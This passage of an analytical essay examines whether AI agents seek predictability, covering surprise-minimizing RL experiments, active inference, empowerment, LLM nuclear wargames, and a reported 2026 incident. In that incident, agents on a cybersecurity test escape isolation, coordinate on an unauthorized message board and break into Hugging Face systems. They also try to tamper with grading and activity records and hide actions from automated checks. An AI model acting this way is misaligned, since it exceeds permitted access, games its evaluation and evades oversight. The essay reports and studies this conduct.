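If the designer penalizes surprise in what the agent sees, the agent can shield itself by staying in the empty room, which works as well as stopping the particle and is easier. Penalizing uncertainty about the present gives the agent a reason to go and look at the particle, but it can learn what it needs by watching. Only a penalty on variety over time requires the agent to control the particle by stopping it.

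The experiments had similar results. When Rhinehart and colleagues applied the 2019 method to what the agent could see, it often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them. The two most effective designs penalized variety in the agent's beliefs about the whole environment, including parts out of sight, and also encouraged exploration. Agents with either design found the particles and stopped them. In a Doom arena, an agent with one design learned to turn steadily and shoot the monsters as they approached, while the information-seeking agent kept a nearby monster in view. In a third test, some agents froze a bouncing box and others pinned it against a wall, where it could still move back and forth.

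To control the particles, the agents needed a model that included them. Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploration policy to find things the agent's model predicted badly, and used what it found to improve the model. An agent that had never learned about the busy room would have had no incentive to go there.

They warn that several robots with this objective might each learn to trap or disable the others, and that a robot among living things might "trap or destroy them" unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. The warning follows from the objective, but the tests made control unusually easy, because tagging a particle always worked and no particle changed its behaviour to avoid being caught. People would respond, as Gallow points out, so trying to control them would add to the variety that the agent is trying to reduce.

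### A threat that the agent cannot stop

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) tested surprise minimization in a task where the agent could only avoid the danger. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and puffed air at them. Simulated agents faced the same task. The mice succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the agents about 80 per cent. When the mice couldn't see the robot, they often waited near the entrance, in 27.7 per cent of runs by the researchers' measure, while the standard agents never did.

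Adding a reward based on surprise minimization didn't make the agents wait. Han and colleagues think this is because it penalizes every unexpected change alike, including an escape from danger to safety. But their version measured how badly the agent's model had predicted the next state, while the original measured how rare that state had been. The paper's reward formula also has the opposite sign from the 2019 one and, read literally, would reward surprise, although the text describes a penalty. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

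A more selective penalty worked better. Han and colleagues lowered the agent's estimate of a situation's value when the expected reward depended heavily on which action it took, as it did when the robot was near. They also had the agent learn from bad experiences as if they were 200 times worse. These agents waited in 32.4 per cent of runs and took 13.89 steps on average, close to the mice's 14.04 and about twice the standard agents' 7.09. Their caution came from penalizing uncertainty where a mistake would matter, which is closer to mission optimization than to avoiding surprise in general.

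### Steadying people's use of energy

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a setting where people are part of the environment. Arnold and colleagues designed a program to set hourly electricity prices for office workers so that they would use less power when the grid charged most for it. The program observes the workers' energy use, so, as they point out, minimizing its surprise is the same as minimizing the day-to-day change in that use.

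The program's total reward is its reward for cheap energy plus α times its reward for familiarity. In simulation, the best value of α was about 0.12. At that value, the program reached its final performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the familiarity reward, and the simulated workers' habits were steadier throughout. The final savings were the same. At α = 0.01 the familiarity reward made no real difference, and at 0.25 or more the program settled on worse prices, perhaps because it explored too little.

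Each step in the simulation is a day, so 50,000 steps would be about 137 years. Arnold and colleagues wanted to refine the program before trying it in a real office, and their results don't show how real workers would respond.

The program learned that the simulated workers reliably moved their consumption when prices rose, and it relied on this, so it did not need to coerce anyone. Their consumption peaked just before the expensive hours, which suited the building's manager. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such a peak would be bad for the grid on a large scale, but the reward did not account for that or for whether people liked having steadier habits. A program can make people more predictable with an ordinary price signal while pursuing a goal that most of them would probably accept.

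### The dark room

Berseth and colleagues took inspiration from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things survive by keeping surprise low. Surprise is hard to calculate directly, so in his theory the brain minimizes free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. Active inference is the part of the theory that covers action. In *Trust as Extended Control*, Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) write that one can avoid surprise by changing one's beliefs or by changing the world.

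The obvious objection is that an animal could avoid nearly all surprise by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes from this example that perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They reply that surprise depends on the agent's own model of the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* formalizes this by distinguishing H[S], the long-run unpredictability of an agent's states, from H[S|m], the long-run surprise of those states under the agent's model *m*. Evolution and experience have given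 people models in which they eat, drink and move about, so most people would find being shut in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might not find it surprising.

Suppose a woman's model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a whole day in a dark room. Such a day carries log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits of surprise, and will keep doing so as long as her model stays the same. If a machine builds its model only from what it has observed, and has spent 99 of its last 100 days in the dark, another dark day carries −log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.01 bits. The reply therefore works for the woman but not for the machine. The 2019 method is like the machine because it normally starts each run without expectations, but its designers can supply some. When Berseth and colleagues put a picture of a checkerboard in the agent's records at the start of a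 Tetris run, the agent tried to build a checkerboard.

The drawback of this reply is that "surprise" no longer has its usual meaning. *Active inference* (2019) explains that the agent seeks outcomes that match its prior preferences, whereas a reinforcement learner seeks rewards. In this sense, defeat surprises a general who prefers victory, even if he has expected it for weeks. Almost any goal can be written as such a preference, including one that makes the world less predictable. Active inference is therefore poor evidence that goal-directed agents in general try to make their surroundings predictable.

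It does give them a reason to learn. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, set out the quantity that such an agent minimizes when it plans, called expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(expected log-probability of the outcomes under its preferences) − (expected information gain)

Suppose waiting scores −1.0 on preferences and provides no information, while scouting scores −1.2 and provides 0.5 units of information. Waiting has an expected free energy of 1.0 and scouting has 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent scouts because it chooses the lower value. Unlike a mission optimizer, this agent values information about the world even when its decision is already clear.

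Ovalle and Lucas also show how an agent can come to favour its own survival. Their agent played Flappy Bird, in which a bird falls unless it keeps flapping and must steer between pipes. It received a signal that was 1 while it was in the game and 0 when it was out, but no reward. Even an untrained bird lasted roughly 19 to 62 time steps, so the agent usually read a 1 and came to expect it. If it expects a 1 with probability 0.95, the surprise is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 for a 0 and only 0.05 for a 1, and the agent learned to keep flying. Berseth and colleagues' Doom players had a similar objective but learned to die. The main difference is that Ovalle and Lucas chose to measure surprise by a signal of the agent's own survival.

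### Rewarding influence

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Hugessen and colleagues define it as the maximal mutual information between an agent's actions and future states. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reveals about another, measured in bits, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Schoeller and colleagues stress that empowerment depends on the actions available to the agent, whether or not it takes them.

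Suppose an agent stands in a room with four doors:

- If all the doors are locked, its empowerment is 0 bits. Nothing surprising can happen either.
- If every door leads reliably to a different place, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- If the agent ends up behind a random door whichever one it chooses, its empowerment is 0 bits, although a great deal happens.

Empowerment thus requires each action to have predictable consequences, and different actions to have different ones. A dark room without exits would satisfy an agent that only wanted to see familiar things, but would be the worst place for an agent that wanted influence. Someone who pushed the influence-seeking agent around at random would reduce its empowerment, giving it a reason to avoid or restrain them, while someone who reliably did what it asked would increase it. Schoeller and colleagues think people come to trust a robot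 in much this way, by learning to predict how it will respond to them.

Empowerment is hard to calculate when there are many possible states and actions. Rhinehart and colleagues tested an agent that estimated its empowerment from images. It didn't learn to stop the particles or the box, and it looked at them only somewhat more often than an agent acting at random. This may be better evidence of how hard empowerment is to estimate than of what a fully capable empowerment maximizer would do.

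### Which designs control, withdraw or explore

| What the designer rewards | What the agent tends to do |
|---|---|
| Familiar observations | Withdraws if it can find somewhere quiet, and otherwise controls what disturbs it |
| Gaining information | Explores and watches |
| Little variety in its beliefs about the whole environment | Explores, then controls |
| Outcomes that match built-in preferences | Explores when it lacks information, and otherwise does whatever the preferences favour |
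| Empowerment | In theory, seeks many reliable options; in Rhinehart and colleagues' tests, did not take control |

A preference for predictability led agents to control their environment when a disturbance would reach them anyway, or when their objective covered things they couldn't see. A force holding a province meets both conditions, because the enemy can come to it and it has to care about roads its sensors don't cover. If the force valued predictability for its own sake, it would probably behave more like the agent that hunts down particles than the one that hides, although its enemy, unlike the particles, could see it coming and move in response.

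## What current AI systems do under uncertainty

An observer can read a surprise minimizer's motive from its reward formula. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such formula to read a motive from, because developers train them first to predict human writing and then to produce answers that people or automated tests rate highly. When a language model attacks in a simulated war, an observer has to infer why from its actions and the reasons it gave.

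### Simulated crises

Payne (2026) reviews two early studies in *AI Arms and Influence*. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggression depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or asked only for the team's decision. The enemy was equally predictable in both formats, so uncertainty about the enemy can't explain that difference.

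Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from thirty options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

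In 95 per cent of games, at least one player reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The category covers everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two options that are only threats, so actual use may have been somewhat less common. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option and the game's accident rule escalated it to all-out war. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The games included no human players for comparison.

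| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | Average error in forecasting the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 85 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 149 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 97 points |

(The percentages are of the games each model played, and the errors are on a scale where a limited nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.)

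Claude forecast best of the three models and reached nuclear use most often, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty about the opponent made models escalate. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's announcements as highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model can forecast well while reporting little confidence. Payne had the models rate their confidence in every forecast, so a researcher could check whether the same model escalated more on turns when it was less confident.

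The direction of the errors may matter more than their size. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55 points on average, and Payne suggests that this may explain some of Gemini's own aggression. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points and was the most restrained. Both models behaved as if they were responding to the danger they expected, and expected danger can justify striking first even when nothing is uncertain. Claude doesn't fit this explanation, because its errors almost cancelled out.

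Nuclear options also made the game less predictable. Each action at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. At 10 per cent, a player who took one such action on each of ten turns would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. A model that chose actions mainly to make outcomes predictable, and took this rule into account, would have had good reason to keep to conventional weapons.

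### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline, only a maximum of forty turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and if nobody had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. Its median highest action was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth.

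This looks like the bold play of a gambler with few bets left. If GPT-5.2 was reasoning this way, it was accepting uncertainty for a chance to win.

However, the same reasoning should have applied in the open-ended games, because the models knew they would end at turn 40. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, one side slowly lost territory for all forty turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A pure mission optimizer on the losing side would probably have tried something bolder near the end. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that only an explicit warning of imminent defeat overcame this reluctance, though he can't confirm this from outside the company. He also argued in an earlier paper that language models behave as prospect theory says people do, taking more risks to avoid a loss than to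 make a gain. Under either explanation, GPT-5.2 would not simply have been maximizing its chance of success.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, since the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes.

### The reasons the models gave

Most of the reasons Payne quotes are about reputation, deterrence and winning. When Claude played a declining power, it argued that backing down would encourage challenges worldwide, and in one instance it added that defeat would end its "personal legacy". When it played a rising power, it argued that it might never have such a good opportunity again. Payne found this reasoning for acting before the balance shifts in every game with a rising and a declining power. It resembles the case for preventive war, which doesn't depend on uncertainty about the rival.

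Fear of surprise was most prominent in a scenario in which each side believes the other is preparing a nuclear strike. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of this scenario, the only time it did so. Claude recognized Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, noticing that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones. This made it more cautious, and it chose to de-escalate.

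GPT-5.2's reasoning came closest to Posen's argument. The model justified its nuclear strikes on the nineteenth turn partly as denying the enemy "freedom of action" before the deadline, which amounts to taking the initiative. But when it played against itself, one reason it gave for restraint was that it wanted to avoid a conventional fight on the opponent's terms. The French army of the 1930s likewise strongly preferred controlled battle and concluded that it should defend.

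Gemini described its own unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns and Claude on 14 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never did. This strategy is meant to make the other side uncertain, which is different from reducing one's own uncertainty. It may come from the role, since Payne's profile of one of the two leaders describes him as unpredictable.

### How much the researchers supplied

Payne told players in the first-strike scenario that the side that struck first would probably survive, that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and that every delay raised the chance of being caught by surprise. In terms of the earlier condition for striking first, he told them that *q*, the chance of an enemy attack, was high and that *s*, the chance of success after being attacked, was close to zero. Any mission optimizer that believed him would probably attack. If it then mentioned surprise,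 it might only be repeating its instructions. Claude attributed its argument that an opportunity might not come again to the scenario.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action each turn gained territory, with some exceptions for nuclear threats that it hadn't backed up. The models never saw the numbers attached to the options, but they could see how the territory changed, so a model that escalated may simply have learned that escalation gained territory.

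Payne also gave one leader a concern for his credibility and the other a concern for state prestige and personal legacy. An experiment would need to remove these motives to test whether a mission alone produces a preference for attack. Claude played its part well when it worried about its legacy, but its reasoning is weak evidence of what software with no career to protect would do.

The answer format may have shaped the reasons the models gave. Payne required a model that chose an action at least as aggressive as its forecast of the opponent's to explain why it accepted the risk "given the stakes". A model that chose something milder had to explain its choice by reference to territory, military strength and the risk of miscalculation. It isn't surprising, then, that many models wrote about stakes or miscalculation.

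In response to the general worry that the prompts shaped the models' behaviour, Payne says that the three models behaved very differently when given the same profiles and scenarios, and that each kept its style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the prompts didn't determine everything, but they could still have pushed all three models in the same direction.

His two roles happen to provide a rough test of the uncertainty explanation. He told State Alpha's leader that the opponent's predictability was low, and State Beta's leader that the opponent's was moderate. If uncertainty encourages attack, models should have been more aggressive as Alpha. But Alpha was also always the aggressor, had more nuclear weapons and fewer troops, and had a more cautious leader, so a difference between the roles would be almost impossible to interpret.

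It is also unclear how much the models' written reasons caused their actions. Payne made the models write their assessments before choosing, so they couldn't have invented them afterwards to justify their choices. Claude's stated limit was to threaten all-out nuclear war but not start it, and it kept to that limit. But GPT-5.2 repeatedly recognized that opponents were exploiting its restraint and stayed restrained. Models also learn from a vast amount of writing about the Cold War and may just be repeating its arguments for attack.

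### Holding the odds fixed

Payne's games didn't vary uncertainty while keeping the chance of success the same, so nobody can use them to tell a dislike of uncertainty from a sensible response to bad odds. An experiment could vary uncertainty alone by making a few changes to a simple order.

Suppose a model must protect a town, and researchers tell it that defending will succeed 60 per cent of the time and attacking 55 per cent. In one version, the enemy will come by a known road. In another, the enemy is equally likely to come by any of four roads, but the defence is equally strong on all of them. The second version adds two bits of uncertainty about the route without changing the odds of success. A model that cared only about protecting the town would defend in both versions, while one that valued predictability for its own sake should attack more often in the second.

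The researchers would also need versions in which attacking is the unpredictable option, because a model might choose to attack only because its training data describes good commanders as doing so. A model that tends to avoid uncertainty should then defend more often, while one that tends to favor attacking should attack as often as before. They could also repeat the experiment with and without a leader who cares about his reputation. Stating the odds makes the test artificial, since real commanders have to estimate them, but it would separate motives that a realistic crisis mixes together.

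### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had given them. Unlike Payne's players, these agents had no leader's reputation to protect, and nobody had told them that whoever struck first would win. They had a task that would be scored, which makes the case closer to one where there is a mission but no careers or budgets are at stake.

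The fullest public evidence on the agents' motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

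Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the required way. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their methods and reject any answers obtained by breaking the rules. They didn't know how this scorer worked and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems.

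METR used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the most common were:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |

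About 60 per cent of the agents seemed to focus mainly on the scorer, and about 30 per cent on solutions or records. This revises Fortune's (2026) late-July report that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding the scorer.

These figures are rough. METR didn't have time to check the labels closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

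### Learning about the scorer or pursuing a score

METR's finding only partly fits the idea of reducing uncertainty by force. The agents lacked information and broke into someone else's systems to get it, but the largest category in the table combines wanting to know how the scorer worked with wanting access to it. Trying to learn the rules is different from trying to control the result, and many agents clearly wanted control, since they were also working on ways to tamper with the grading and with the records of what they had done.

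Some agents appear to have valued information for its effect on the score. One had prepared an experiment on the scoring process but dropped it minutes before submitting its work. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent of spoiling its task. An agent that wanted to reduce its uncertainty regardless of the score would have run the experiment.

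The agent that had organized much of the earlier research also seemed to focus less on Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection between it and the test. METR thinks the lack of useful results contributed to the drop in activity there on 12 July, although many agents had stopped running at the same time for other reasons.

Other behaviour is harder to explain as agents pursuing their own scores. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in hoping to find something interesting. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent his company observed "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. Several of these agents thought they had already failed their own task, so they had little to lose. Pursuit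 of a score can still explain these experiments, but only if the agents also cared about other agents' scores.

Training may partly explain this. According to the news site CyberScoop's (2026) summary of OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour behind the intrusion began more than two months earlier. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some of the agents may have been following previously rewarded habits without working out whether those habits would help this time.

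The agents also faced another kind of uncertainty, because their working environments kept restarting without warning. They responded in all three of the ways open to any decision-maker. Some kept copies of their notes where a restart couldn't erase them, which is shielding. Others recorded the times of the restarts and looked for a pattern, which is learning, although at least two confidently predicted a wave of restarts that never came. A few tried to cause a restart themselves, which is control, because they hoped it would help them cheat for a better score. After one of these attempts apparently ended an agent's run for good, the others became much more careful about causing restarts.

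The agents coordinated with one another rather than treating one another as sources of uncertainty to remove. They assigned jobs, agreed on signals for stopping or vetoing an action, and in some cases signed their messages so that others could check who had sent them. This let each agent better predict its partners and use their work. The agents did not show Hugging Face the same consideration, but METR found little sign that they were trying to control people. They tried mostly to conceal things from automated checks, and only very rarely from humans.

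The agents feared a check on how they obtained their answers, but according to METR, OpenAI wasn't doing one. The agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Telling them in their instructions that there was no such check would have removed much of the reason for the attack. It would also have made cheating easier, so telling them wouldn't by itself show whether they cared about the uncertainty or the score.

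A comparison could help show why agents break into outside systems. Researchers could repeat the test safely, with simulated outside systems, and truthfully tell one group of agents that only the answer counts. They could truthfully tell another group that a scorer will examine their methods, and describe exactly how. Neither group would then be uncertain about the scorer. If agents break in only to reduce that uncertainty, both groups should leave the outside systems alone. If they are pursuing a score, the first group should submit its answers and stop, while the second might still break in to tamper with the grading. Agents with a general habit of exploring would probably break in whichever group they were in.
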